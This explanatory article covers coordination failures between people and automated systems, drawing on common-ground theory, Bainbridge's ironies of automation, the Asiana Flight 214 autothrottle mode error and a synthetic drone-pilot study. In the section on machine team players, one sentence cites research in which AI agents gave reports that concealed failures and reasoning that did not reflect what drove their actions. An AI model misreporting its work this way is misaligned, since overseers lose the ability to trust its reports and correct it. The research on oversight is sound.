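# Coordination failures in human–AI teams, and the human operator as passive monitor

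## What working together requires, and how people came to be monitors

A human–AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems whose tasks depend on each other and serve a shared goal. For example, a programmer and a coding agent (software that uses a language model to plan and carry out many steps by itself) form a team. Most of what researchers know about such teams comes from older pairings, such as pilots with autopilots and plant operators with automatic controllers. Human factors, the field that studies these pairings, draws on psychology and engineering. Its researchers were collecting cases of people misreading their machines long before language models existed.

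Researchers disagree about whether "team" is the right word. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review written with military uses in mind, counts a machine as a team member only if its work and the people's work depend on each other and it can operate with some autonomy. A soldier's gun, helmet and map do not qualify. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that "teammate" promises more than designers can deliver. He prefers "supertools" or "active appliances", which make it clear that the machine serves people. The review concedes that current systems fall well short of a good teammate, but keeps the term because it directs attention to what a good teammate would have to do. It adds that team members need not have equal authority or ability, since armed forces have long worked with birds and other animals.

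Both sides want the person to stay in charge. Engineers have an older name for this arrangement, supervisory control. The person sets the goals, watches whether operations are normal, and steps in when they are not. So the person has to coordinate with the machine as a partner and catch its failures as a supervisor. These two jobs have largely separate literatures.

### Two cars in convoy

Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way. Alice does, and she is going somewhere near his house, so Bob will follow her car. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, use this example, which they simplified from earlier work by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, to show how much two people have to settle before they can do something together. Alice has to drive differently from usual, without weaving through traffic, running red lights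 or taking the quick but complicated shortcut.

Now suppose a third person arranged the convoy and the two drivers never spoke. Bob sees Alice turn down one side street after another, decides that she is lost, and leaves. Alice circles back to look for him. Or Bob briefly takes a wrong turn, and Alice concludes that he has recognised the neighbourhood and no longer needs her. In both cases, the drivers make reasonable guesses about each other from too little information.

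The convoy is a joint activity, meaning that what each party does depends on what the other does. Klein and colleagues add that the parties must also intend to work together. Two researchers who each write half a paper and paste the halves together are working in parallel rather than jointly. By these criteria, a person who gives a machine a task and collects the result an hour later is barely in a joint activity with it, at least until something goes wrong and the person has to step in partway through.

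Joint activity depends on what Klein and colleagues call the basic compact, a usually unspoken agreement to cooperate and to maintain that cooperation. Each party accepts some loss on its own short-term goals, as Alice does in accepting a slower drive. Each also acknowledges the other's signals and corrects misunderstandings when it notices them. Anyone who intends to drop out says so first, which Bob and Alice fail to do. The parties must constantly renew the compact, and it can be weaker or stronger. Some teams choose simpler plans because they know they could not coordinate a complicated one.

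For the compact to work, the parties need interpredictability, meaning that each can predict the others' actions well enough to plan its own. This depends mainly on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that the parties share and know they share. A relay runner can give the runner ahead a whole instruction with the word "stick" because both have practised the handover. Common ground comes from people's prior training, conventions and history together, from what has happened since they began the work, and from what they can see of it now. Klein and colleagues insist that common ground is a process of checking and repair. It constantly erodes because people see different data and interpret the same data differently.

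The parties must also be able to redirect one another as conditions change, a property called directability. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, pair it with observability as the two properties that designers have to build into a machine from the beginning. Observability is how far a person can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. The second part is harder to provide. A status light can show that a controller is running without showing what it will do in thirty seconds. Directability is worth little without observability, because a person who can't see trouble coming has no reason to intervene. Christoffersen and Woods also argue, in contrast to the usual focus on human error, that many systems of people and machines perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate poorly.

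### How common ground breaks down

Klein and colleagues found one kind of failure so often in the incidents they studied that they named it the fundamental common ground breakdown.

1. A believes that B has a certain piece of information.
2. B doesn't have it, and doesn't know that he ought to.
3. So B doesn't ask for it.
4. A takes the absence of a question as confirmation that B has it.

The fourth step is the harmful one, because from then on A interprets whatever B does using the false assumption. A explains away the first oddities, and their understandings of the situation grow further apart until something happens that makes no sense to one of them.

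In their main example, an everyday one, Gary has given a talk in Scotland and can't repeat it in Vienna, so his colleague Dave will go instead and use the same presentation. Gary asks an assistant, Veronica, to send Dave the presentation. She sends the slide file, but Gary meant everything he had used, including the handouts for an exercise, which were in a separate text file. Dave confirms that he has received the material from Veronica, and Gary relaxes. Gary learns only through a chance conversation the day before the flight that Dave is inventing material to fill the gaps.

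Dave's confirmation misled because it showed only that a file had arrived. Klein and colleagues explain this with a ladder from the psycholinguist Herbert Clark, in which a listener first attends to a message, then perceives its content, then understands it, then acts on it. Inferring an earlier step from a later one is usually safe, since somebody who acts on a message has probably read it, but inferring a later step from an earlier one is risky. Klein and colleagues doubt that the obvious remedy, making people report back what they have understood, would have helped here, because Veronica would have spelled out what she was sending only if she had been unsure, and in that case she would have asked. They think Gary should have explained his purpose, which was for Dave to run the same session in Vienna that he had run in Scotland.

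The same thing happens when one of the team members is a machine. In a simulator study by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, which Klein and colleagues retell, a pilot enters a landing approach into the flight computer together with several altitude limits. Air traffic control then changes the runway. The pilot enters the new runway and assumes that the altitude limits still stand, as they would with a human copilot. The software deletes them, and the only sign is that two indications vanish from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or never understood what had happened, 12 noticed but were too late to keep the aircraft within the limits, and two caught it in time.

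Results from eighteen pilots and one awkward piece of software are weak evidence of how often this happens in general, but the mechanism applies more widely. The pilots took the computer's silence as evidence of shared knowledge, as Gary did with Dave's, but a flight computer's silence is not evidence of that. Also, only the pilot could repair the misunderstanding. Dave might have become suspicious and asked about the handouts, whereas this computer had no function for detecting that the pilot's expectations no longer matched its settings.

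### What a machine would have to do

Klein and colleagues derive from these conditions a list of requirements for a machine to count as a team player. One version has six items and another has ten. In the longer version, the machine must enter a basic compact, model the other participants' intentions, be predictable, be directable, reveal its status and intentions, interpret other people's signals, negotiate goals, support planning as a collaboration, help to manage attention, and help to limit the effort of coordinating. Several of these are best considered together because they affect one another.

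The 2004 machines looked weakest at modelling a partner's intentions. A route planner could find the fastest or shortest road but not the least confusing one, which depends on how well the driver knows the area and which landmarks she would recognise. A chatbot of 2026 can ask her about landmarks, so this example is more dated than the rest of the compact. A machine would still have to detect and report a loss of coordination with its partner, and report when it can no longer do its part. These reports are useful only if they are accurate, however fluent they are, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points to research in which agents produced reports that concealed failures, and reasoning that did not reflect what had driven their actions.

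The more a system adapts to its user, the harder it becomes for the user to predict, and the more reluctant the user may be to settle into habits around it. Klein and colleagues think this problem can be reduced to some extent by what they call policies, which are explicit limits on an agent's behaviour that a separate mechanism enforces from outside the agent. A person can tighten a policy immediately, without rewriting the agent or relying on its cooperation, which supports directability. Policies also make at least part of the agent's behaviour predictable, though they don't make its behaviour within the limits any clearer.

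Signalling is difficult to design well. When ice builds up on a wing or an engine slowly loses power, the autopilot silently compensates more and more until it nears the limit of its authority. The crew then take over an aircraft that is already difficult to fly. A human copilot would have mentioned having to hold the controls further and further over. The usual fix is an alarm, but designers tend to set its threshold too low, so that it becomes a nuisance and people disconnect it, or too high, so that it comes late. Sarter and her colleagues had more success with cues felt on the skin, which let pilots stay vaguely aware of the automation's activity without interrupting their work.

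Goals shift in the middle of a task, so people who work together treat plans as provisional. Conventional planning software takes in a set of goals and produces a finished plan, without allowing for later discussion. A machine that cannot represent its own goals in a form that others can question makes it harder for a team to revise its plans.

Team members also need to manage one another's attention, and a shared screen does not do this for them. During an army exercise, a brigade commander heard about an important event over the radio and saw it appear on the large common display. He then called a staff member to make sure the man had seen it, because the technology could not show the commander this. By contrast, flight controllers at NASA's Johnson Space Center listened to a colleague's voice channel before interrupting him, to judge how busy he was and whether the question could wait.

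The last requirement is to limit the effort that coordination takes. People lose time when they wait for one another, hand work over, or have to work out which of many parts has failed. They also lose time when some of them keep following the old plan after it has changed. A 400-metre relay with 24 fresh runners would be slower than one with four because of the extra handovers. But a designer can't simply minimise the effort, because cutting back on signals saves effort only until the first breakdown.

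Klein and colleagues drew up the list by observing incidents and reasoning about them, and did not test the items one by one. They doubted that machines could ever fully enter a compact; the best they could imagine was something like a young child on the team. The framework is still in use. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) condenses a review of 120 articles into fourteen rules for designers. One rule is to show data in context. For example, a resting heart rate that sets off a hospital alarm may be normal for a marathon runner, and a nurse can see this quickly if the display includes the patient's baseline. Eight practitioners tried out an early version of the rules, and thirteen more used a revised set to rate real technologies. These trials are evidence that designers can apply the rules, but they don't show whether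 teams then coordinate better.

### The operator who is left over

Research on the supervisor's job is more pessimistic, and much of it goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which mainly concerns chemical and power plants. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and try to remove the operator from the system. The operator is left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. The two remaining duties are to monitor the automatic system and to take over when it fails.

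Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects, and overshoots again. A formerly experienced operator who has spent months watching may behave like the inexperienced one, and he can't easily tell whether the swings on his dials come from the fault or from his own corrections. He also needs more skill than average, because he is taking over when something unusual has happened.

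The operator also needs two kinds of knowledge. One is a general understanding of how the plant behaves, which people acquire and keep through use. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills. The other is knowledge of what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time, so he bases his decisions on what he can take in at a glance.

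Bainbridge calls monitoring an "impossible task" for two reasons. The first is the vigilance decrement. Even well-motivated people cannot keep up effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. So an alarm has to detect problems, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The second reason is that the plant's owners installed the computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, even though human judgement was supposedly not good enough for this work in the first place.

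Her remedies are mostly expensive. She recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is cheap and simple. If a failure would run its course in seconds and no reliable automatic response exists, she says the plant should not be built unless the consequences of failure are acceptable. In other cases, operators should run the process by hand for a short time in every shift or train on simulators, though simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which almost never need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. She also cites evidence that automation can help. In one comparison, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator.

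*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on scattered industrial studies, so its conclusions don't automatically apply to office work with AI systems that write text and code. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites 2024 work by Simkute and colleagues to support the claim that the same ironies arise when generative AI shifts knowledge workers from producing content to verifying it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a shift from supervising processes to evaluating AI-generated work, and warns that users can keep reviewing and approving an agent's actions while paying only superficial attention. Mitchell and colleagues make the strongest claim, that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities oversight needs, but theirs is a position paper and they describe the evidence as still emerging.

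Someone reviewing a finished document has an advantage over a plant operator, because the document does not change while they check it. Bainbridge ended by noting that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are free of time pressure, so her point about checking a computer in real time applies less to somebody who reads a piece of code at leisure. Her point about fading skill still applies in full. Reviewers may also have little leisure in practice, since Mitchell and colleagues stress that agents generate plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anybody can meaningfully review them.

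At the moment of takeover, the operator lacks what is now called situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. A driver has it when she sees brake lights ahead, understands that the traffic is stopping, and expects the lorry behind her to need more room than she does. Mitchell and colleagues define the term by perception and comprehension alone, but projection matters most for a monitor, because he has to act before a limit is exceeded. Bainbridge had earlier described much the same thing without using the term. She wrote that the manual operator carries in his head the predictions and decisions he has already made from the raw readings, more than the readings themselves, and that these predictions and decisions take time to build up. People who were not doing the task themselves lack them, and experimenters later measured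 the result as the out-of-the-loop problem.

When a person and a machine fail together, the question of why they failed to coordinate is easily confused with the question of why the monitor failed to notice. Coordination may have failed because a signal never came, or because it meant something different to the person than to the designer. The monitor may have missed evidence that was in plain view. These failures call for different repairs. A clearer display helps a pilot who is looking for the right thing in the wrong place, but may do very little for one who stopped looking after a hundred uneventful flights. A single event can raise both questions. In the runway study, two indications did disappear from the screen, and the count of pilots who missed them cannot show how much was due to the display and how much to the pilots' monitoring.

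## Asiana Flight 214: pilots who misread what the autothrottle was doing

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul hit the seawall in front of runway 28L at San Francisco in clear weather and light wind. Three of the 291 passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The report found that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, did not monitor their airspeed adequately, and abandoned the landing too late. The pilot who switched off the speed control thought it was still working until just before the crash.

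### An approach that began too high

The pilot at the controls was a captain with 9,684 flying hours who was moving to the 777 from the Airbus A320. He had 33.5 hours of supervised flying in the 777, according to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), which follows the NTSB report closely. The instructor beside him had 3,208 hours in the type but had never before supervised a trainee on a real flight. A relief first officer observed from a third seat. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to this runway was out of service, so the pilot had to judge the descent by eye, which he had never done in a 777 outside the simulator. He later told investigators he had been "very concerned" about it, Claims Journal reported in *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn't Understand to Idle* (2013).

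A controller asked the crew to keep to 180 knots until five miles from the airport. When the pilot selected that lower speed, the autopilot raised the nose to slow the aircraft, which flattened the descent and left the aircraft above its proper path. It was still about 400 feet too high at five nautical miles.

The autothrottle controls engine thrust by moving the thrust levers. In speed mode, it adjusts thrust to hold the airspeed the crew selected. In hold mode, its motors disengage and the levers stay wherever the pilot puts them. Cox, an NTSB investigator, explains that Boeing added hold mode to give pilots more flexibility. On older models, a pilot who wanted to change thrust briefly had to disconnect the autothrottle first.

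To descend faster, the pilot selected an autopilot mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to an altitude the crew has entered. In this mode, the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, while the autothrottle sets climb thrust if the target altitude is above the aircraft and idle thrust if it is below. Less than a minute earlier, the pilot had entered 3,000 feet, the altitude to which the crew would climb if they abandoned the landing. This is a routine precaution, and he apparently forgot he had taken it. Because the aircraft was at about 1,500 feet, the thrust levers moved forward and the nose began to rise.

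The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. When they reached idle, the autothrottle changed to hold mode, in which it does not move the levers. No automatic system was now controlling the airspeed, because the autopilot, which had been controlling it by raising and lowering the nose, was off. The crew had flown with the autothrottle in hold mode earlier in the descent without trouble, but the autopilot was on then.

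The pilot believed that the autothrottle was "always working" and would go back to controlling speed after he had moved the levers. He also relied on a backup that pilots call "wake-up", which reconnects a disconnected autothrottle and adds thrust if the aircraft gets too slow. He had seen this in the simulator and told investigators that it had astonished him. But wake-up did not work in hold mode, so with the autothrottle connected and in hold, the aircraft lacked the low-speed protection it would have had with the autothrottle disconnected.

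The times and speeds below come from the NTSB's history of the flight, which Albright reproduces in *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*. The speed and height in the second-to-last row come instead from the NTSB's presentation to its board, and those in the last row come from Lacagnina's article.

| Time | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:28.8 | 1,500 | 169 | The autopilot disconnects, three seconds after the pilot selects flight level change |
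| 11:26:38 | 1,300 | 165 | Five seconds after the change to hold mode, the pilot selects a target of 137 knots |
| 11:26:54.9 | 1,000 | 151 | The aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute |
| 11:27:14.8 | 500 | 137 | The airspeed reaches the target, with the engines still at idle |
| 11:27:24.1 | 331 | 130 | The airspeed is below the reference landing speed of 132 knots |
| 11:27:31.0 | 219 | 122 | All four approach lights beside the runway show red, meaning far too low |
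| 11:27:39.3 | 124 | 114 | A caution alert sounds |
| 11:27:42.8 | 90 | 110 | The instructor calls "speed" and pushes the levers forward |
| 11:27:46.4 | 39 | 103 | The control column shakes to warn of a stall |

The first half of this loss of speed was intentional, since the aircraft had to slow down to land. At 500 feet, where Asiana's procedures required the crew to check that the approach was stable, the airspeed was exactly right and the runway lights showed the aircraft only slightly high. But the engines were running at 24 percent of their rated fan speed instead of about 56, and the descent was much too steep, so the aircraft would soon be too slow and too low.

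Three seconds after the autothrottle changed to hold mode, the instructor said "speed", and the pilot replied with the target, 137 knots. Someone then set this number on the control panel, but the setting no longer affected thrust. Later the instructor said "it's low". Lacagnina reports that the pilot apparently thought he meant the flight path and pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft further. Informa Markets notes that pulling back would have worked on the Airbus the pilot had flown until recently.

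Turning off both pilots' flight directors at the same time could have prevented the crash. A flight director displays bars that show a pilot how to steer, and each pilot has a separate switch for it. If the autopilot is disengaged, turning both off returns the 777's autothrottle to speed mode. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of turning both off on a visual approach and then turning the instructor's side back on, but on this flight the two were never off at the same time. NTSB's *Operational Factors*, the presentation to the board, notes that Boeing's manuals did not mention the practice.

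### Mode errors and automation surprise

A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the person believes the machine is in, but is wrong in the mode it is actually in. The pilot made two such errors. He selected flight level change, which would have taken him down if the selected altitude had been below him, and he raised the nose, which would have been safe if the autothrottle had been in speed mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, treats such errors as joint failures of the person and the machine. They happen only when the person loses track of the mode and the designer has given the same control different effects in different modes.

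When the nose rose, the pilot experienced an automation surprise, which is when an automated system does something its supervisor did not expect. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, collected such surprises from airline pilots. They sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Forty-five percent agreed that the flight management system, the computer that plans and flies the route, still had modes and features they did not understand. Among pilots who had never flown a computerised cockpit before, 54 percent agreed, compared with 11 percent of those who had, although the second group had only 19 pilots.

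Sarter and Woods also asked the pilots for particular incidents, and received 28 reports of the system changing mode without a command from the pilot. In a typical case, the pilot has chosen a rate of climb or descent, the airspeed goes outside its allowed range, and the system switches modes to protect the aircraft. The rate of climb or descent can then change sharply. In another 25 reports, pilots could not picture the descent path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what the computer did.

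One incident resembles the San Francisco approach in that an altitude someone had entered earlier for a good reason determined what the automation did later. Controllers had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not change the cruising altitude in the computer. The aircraft stayed level when it should have begun its descent, and by the time the crew had worked out why, the airspeed had dropped from 280 knots to 190.

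These are counts of reports, so they don't show how often the surprises happened in normal flying. Only 15 percent of the pilots surveyed replied, and they may have been the ones with the most to complain about. But Sarter and Woods also observed crews learning to use a computerised cockpit in a simulator. Together, the two studies suggested that pilots became good at routine operations, though even those with considerable experience had trouble following the system in some situations. Sarter and Woods's simulator experiment with the runway change showed the same difficulty under controlled conditions.

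In a later paper, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods argue that this problem comes with flexibility, because each added mode gives the crew another way to do a task but also another thing to understand and track. In San Francisco, the autothrottle went into hold mode as a side effect when the pilot pulled the levers back for a different reason, and neither pilot chose it. The only notice was a change of wording on a display, highlighted for ten seconds. Lacagnina quotes the NTSB as unsurprised that the crew missed it, since research shows that pilots often miss unexpected mode changes. The pilot then relied on the autothrottle to control airspeed, although by the system's logic he had just taken over the thrust himself.

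The display showed the current mode but not what would follow from it, which is the harder part of observability. To infer from "HOLD" that the aircraft would get too slow, the pilot had to know that the autopilot was off, that the levers were at idle, and that the autothrottle's wake-up function would not operate.

### What the mode error does and doesn't explain

The approach was already in trouble before the pilot selected flight level change. When Boeing's test pilots tried to continue the approach in a simulator from the final approach fix, about five miles out, they could not stabilize the aircraft by 500 feet without descending faster than Asiana allowed. Weak manual flying explains much of the trouble. Asiana wanted its crews to use as much automation as possible, and they usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. In the last minute, the pilot also neglected to trim the aircraft,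 or adjust it so that the control column needs no force. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports NTSB investigator William Bramble's explanation that the pilot was already pulling with 15 or 20 pounds of force at approach speed, so he was less likely to feel the few extra pounds that would have indicated he was slowing down. His failure to trim is an example of the loss of manual skill that Bainbridge predicted, although he may simply have brought the habit from the Airbus, which he did not trim by hand.

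Fatigue probably worsened the crew's performance. They were landing at an hour when people on Korean time are normally asleep, and the pilot had slept too little before the flight. But fatigue cannot explain his false belief about the autothrottle, since other pilots and instructors at Asiana shared it when interviewed on the ground.

Boeing pointed to the crew's monitoring. According to AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014), it cited "numerous cues", both visible and felt, that had alerted them. It is true that the airspeed, the engine readings and the position of the levers were all in front of the pilots. By the NTSB's estimate, however, the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low airspeed and the pilot at least 24. Bramble attributes this largely to expectation. People look where they think they are needed, and both men thought the autothrottle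 was looking after the speed. So the poor monitoring was partly a result of the mode error, and it is misleading to count it as a separate cause. (Experimenters have studied this tendency under the name of automation complacency.)

Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to maintain airspeed and to abandon the landing in time. But KQED reported that the airline also argued that the crew had reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft flying fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so in hold mode. Asiana also complained that the low-speed alert came too late, and the NTSB partly agreed. Boeing had designed the alert to prevent stalls at cruising altitude, where there is more room to recover. On this flight it sounded seven seconds before the stall warning.

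The best evidence for the airline's view is that other people also misunderstood the feature. FlightGlobal quotes the NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt, a former airline captain, as saying that a test pilot for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not understood it on the similar Boeing 787. The head of training at a large 777 operator told the NTSB that he did not think it was widely known. Sumwalt later wrote for Informa Markets that experienced pilots called it the "FLCH trap", after the abbreviation for flight level change. Four years after the crash, he asked a United Airlines captain whether the autothrottle would wake up in hold mode, and the captain got it wrong. These are anecdotes about a few individuals, and airlines had flown the 777 with automatic throttles for 18 years before the crash, which is evidence against the airline's view. But the anecdotes make it hard to attribute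 the error to one pilot's poor training.

It is less clear how far the documents were to blame. Sumwalt wrote that neither Boeing's manuals nor Asiana's training mentioned the exception. However, maui (2019), in *FLCH*, posted an extract from the NTSB report on a pilots' forum, and it contains a note, apparently from Boeing's manual, that lists flight level change among the conditions in which the autothrottle would not activate. The NTSB's own wording, that Boeing had "inadequately described" the system, fits this note better than Sumwalt's account does. One of Asiana's ground instructors said that he had warned the pilot's class about the exception. According to Cox, the instructor called it an "anomaly", and Asiana neither changed its manuals nor asked Boeing about it. If he did give the warning, it evidently made less of an impression than the simulator demonstration.

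None of this excuses the crew's decision to continue below 500 feet. The engines were at idle and the descent rate was above Asiana's limit, and either was reason enough to climb away and try again. If they had done so then, more than 30 seconds before the stall warning, the mode error would have done no harm. But the NTSB cited industry figures showing that pilots continue about 97 percent of unstable approaches to a landing. The Asiana pilots were also failing to coordinate with each other, as well as with the autothrottle. Each thought the decision to go around belonged to the other. The instructor had been doing some of the pilot's work and the pilot had been deferring to him, so the usual callouts lapsed, including the one that would have told the instructor about flight level change.

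### What changed afterwards

The NTSB issued 27 recommendations, many of them about firefighting and injuries. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to the FAA asked for better training on the 777's autothrottle, including a demonstration of the conditions in which it does not protect against low speed. It also sought a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed, and design requirements for alerts that account for height and engine response. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to Asiana called for stricter callouts, supervision of new instructors, more manual flying, and a rule to turn off both flight directors when nobody is following them. Asiana has since added straight-in visual approaches to its training.

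The board found that a working wake-up would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact and might have prevented the accident, but it did not ask Boeing to redesign the feature. Sumwalt proposed that recommendation and lost the vote three to one. He reports that Boeing made the change a few years later, and that wake-up on the 777 now also works in hold mode.

This removes one hazard from one system. In *Autopilot Flight Director System* (2022), the FAA told operators of the 777 and 787 about another. The autopilot system could latch in altitude-hold mode on takeoff, and crews might mishandle the mode display. The FAA did not consider the problem unsafe enough to order a repair.

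## A synthetic pilot in a three-person drone crew

Between 2011 and 2016, researchers in Arizona and at the US Air Force Research Laboratory worked on a program that flew a simulated drone while two people did the rest of the crew's work. Unlike the 777's autothrottle, it could exchange typed English messages with its crew. The researchers wanted to know whether a program could hold one of the crew's three jobs as a colleague, without a person supervising it. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the project's main experiments.

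### Information, negotiation, feedback

The crew has to photograph ground targets. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each waypoint. The pilot controls heading, altitude and airspeed. The photographer adjusts the camera and takes the pictures. To do this, the photographer needs the aircraft at an altitude and speed that suit the camera. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually has 11 or 12 targets.

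At each target, the messages should follow a fixed order. The navigator tells the pilot about the target (information), the pilot and photographer agree on an altitude and airspeed (negotiation), and the photographer tells the other two whether the picture is good, so that they can move on (feedback). The researchers time these messages and calculate a coordination score, K, for each target:

K = (time of feedback − time of information) / (time of feedback − time of negotiation)

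If the navigator sends the details at 0 seconds, the pilot and photographer negotiate at 60, and the photographer reports a good picture at 100, K is 100 / 40, or 2.5. If they negotiate at 0 seconds and the details arrive at 60, with the report still at 100, K is 40 / 100, or 0.4. A score below 1 means the crew negotiated before it had the information. K does not measure speed, since doubling the times in the first example to 0, 120 and 200 seconds would still give 2.5.

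A higher K isn't necessarily better either. In an early experiment with 20 all-human crews, those who typed had lower scores than those who talked over an intercom, partly because recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a typed message. Cooke and colleagues concluded only that the two groups coordinated differently. They also look at how steady K is from one target to the next, and it was steadier in the crews who typed.

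The score is based on a theory called interactive team cognition, which holds that a team's thinking consists more of its members' interactions than of the knowledge they hold. Three people may together know everything they need and still miss the target because the pilot received the altitude limit late. Klein and colleagues' account of common ground gives shared knowledge a larger role. A practical advantage of the interactive theory is that researchers can study a team through its message log, which works equally well when one member is a program.

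The researchers also sort messages into pushing and pulling. Pushing is telling a teammate something before being asked, as when a pilot announces that he is at 2,500 feet. Pulling is asking a teammate for information. As human crews gain experience, they tend to push more and pull less, because they learn what their teammates will need and when.

### A cognitive model in the pilot's seat

The Air Force laboratory built the synthetic pilot in ACT-R, a framework that psychologists use to simulate human memory, perception and action. The pilot had about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, which made it one of the largest cognitive models of its time. Separate components interpreted messages, composed them, flew the aircraft and kept track of the situation.

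The model scored 889 out of 1,000 on a measure of the pilot's own performance in 120 test runs with simple software agents as its partners. The measure deducts points for alarms, warnings, straying off course and visiting waypoints in the wrong order. Human novices averaged about 765 in the main experiment, where the model's score fell to 608 with human partners.

Thirty crews each flew five missions. The pilot was the model in ten crews, a novice in another ten, and a trained experimenter in the remaining ten. The experimenter followed a script for asking for information and passing it on at the right moments. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) is the journal version of this comparison. The figures below are averages from Cooke and colleagues.

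| Measure | Model as pilot | Novice as pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target-processing efficiency (out of 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Rated quality of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The team score depends mostly on how fast the crew takes good photographs, with deductions for missed targets and for time spent in a warning or alarm state. The model's crews scored slightly higher than the novices' crews, but the difference was not statistically reliable. With only ten crews in each group, the lack of a reliable difference doesn't show that the two kinds of pilot were equally good.

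The model's crews were reliably the worst on target-processing efficiency. This measure subtracts one point for each second the aircraft spends inside the target area and 200 points for a bad or missed photograph. The model's crews scored 46 points below the novices' crews, which would mean 46 extra seconds per target if there were no photograph penalties, but penalties probably account for some of the gap. Efficiency depends heavily on the exchange between pilot and photographer as the aircraft reaches the target, so poor coordination by the pilot lowers this score more than the overall score.

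The novice pilots improved between the first and fourth missions, while the model got worse. Its scores also varied about three times as much as theirs. Only the crews with the experimenter improved their team scores over the same period.

### How the people adapted to the model

The model requested information it needed but rarely volunteered any. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019), which summarizes three of the project's experiments, attributes this to the model's design. The designers had given it knowledge of its own task but very little of its partners', so a photographer who needed the altitude usually had to ask for it.

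The people's behaviour changed too. Inquiries about other members' status fell from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the fifth in the novices' crews, and from 17.9 to 12.7 in the experimenter's crews, as one would expect if people were learning to supply information before anyone asked. In the model's crews, inquiries hardly changed, going from 5.5 to 5.8. These crews also gave the fewest status updates and had to repeat their requests most often.

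Cooke and colleagues summarise this as more pulling than pushing, which is a little misleading because the all-human crews did more of both, as the 2019 article confirms. The crews with the model asked fewer questions than the others from the beginning, and they did not develop the habit of anticipating one another.

The researchers attribute this to entrainment, in which one member's way of communicating spreads to the others. If the pilot never offers information early and always asks for what it needs eventually, the navigator has little example to follow and can simply wait to be asked. When the experimenter played the pilot, entrainment helped the crew. Much of the script consisted of questions, which count as pulling, but they came early enough to show the other two members what the pilot would need next time. Whether a question helped or hindered the crew therefore depended a good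 deal on its timing.

Some of the stiffness in the model's crews may have come from the instructions rather than the model's behaviour, because its human partners had to write to a template. For each waypoint, the navigator had to send five plain sentences in one message, giving its name, its type, the airspeed limits, the altitude limits and the radius within which a photograph counted. If the navigator split the message and the photographer's request to climb arrived between the two halves, the model might apply the request to the wrong waypoint. The instructions also warned against abbreviations and spelling mistakes, and told people not to assume that their colleagues were native speakers of English. The crews with a novice pilot could write as they liked.

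The model's trouble with shorthand was a limitation of the technology of its time, and today's language-model agents would not need such a template. But the crews most lacked the ability to anticipate needs, such as knowing that the photographer will need the altitude in twenty seconds, which is different from reading her messages correctly.

The scores also leave out some of the model's worst failures. In four of its 50 missions, it stopped interacting with its partners even when they sent well-formed messages on time. Cooke and colleagues treated the scores for those missions as missing and filled them in by multiple imputation, which estimates several plausible values from the rest of the data and combines the results. This is reasonable for studying how the model coordinates when it is working, but generous as a measure of its usefulness to a real crew, which would have had to cope with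 these failures.

### When people only heard that the pilot was synthetic

Before the model was ready, the researchers tested whether simply believing a colleague is a machine changes how people work with it. Twenty crews flew five missions with a human pilot in another room. The experimenters told the navigator and photographer in ten crews that the pilot was a computer program, and told those in the other ten that the pilot was a person somewhere else.

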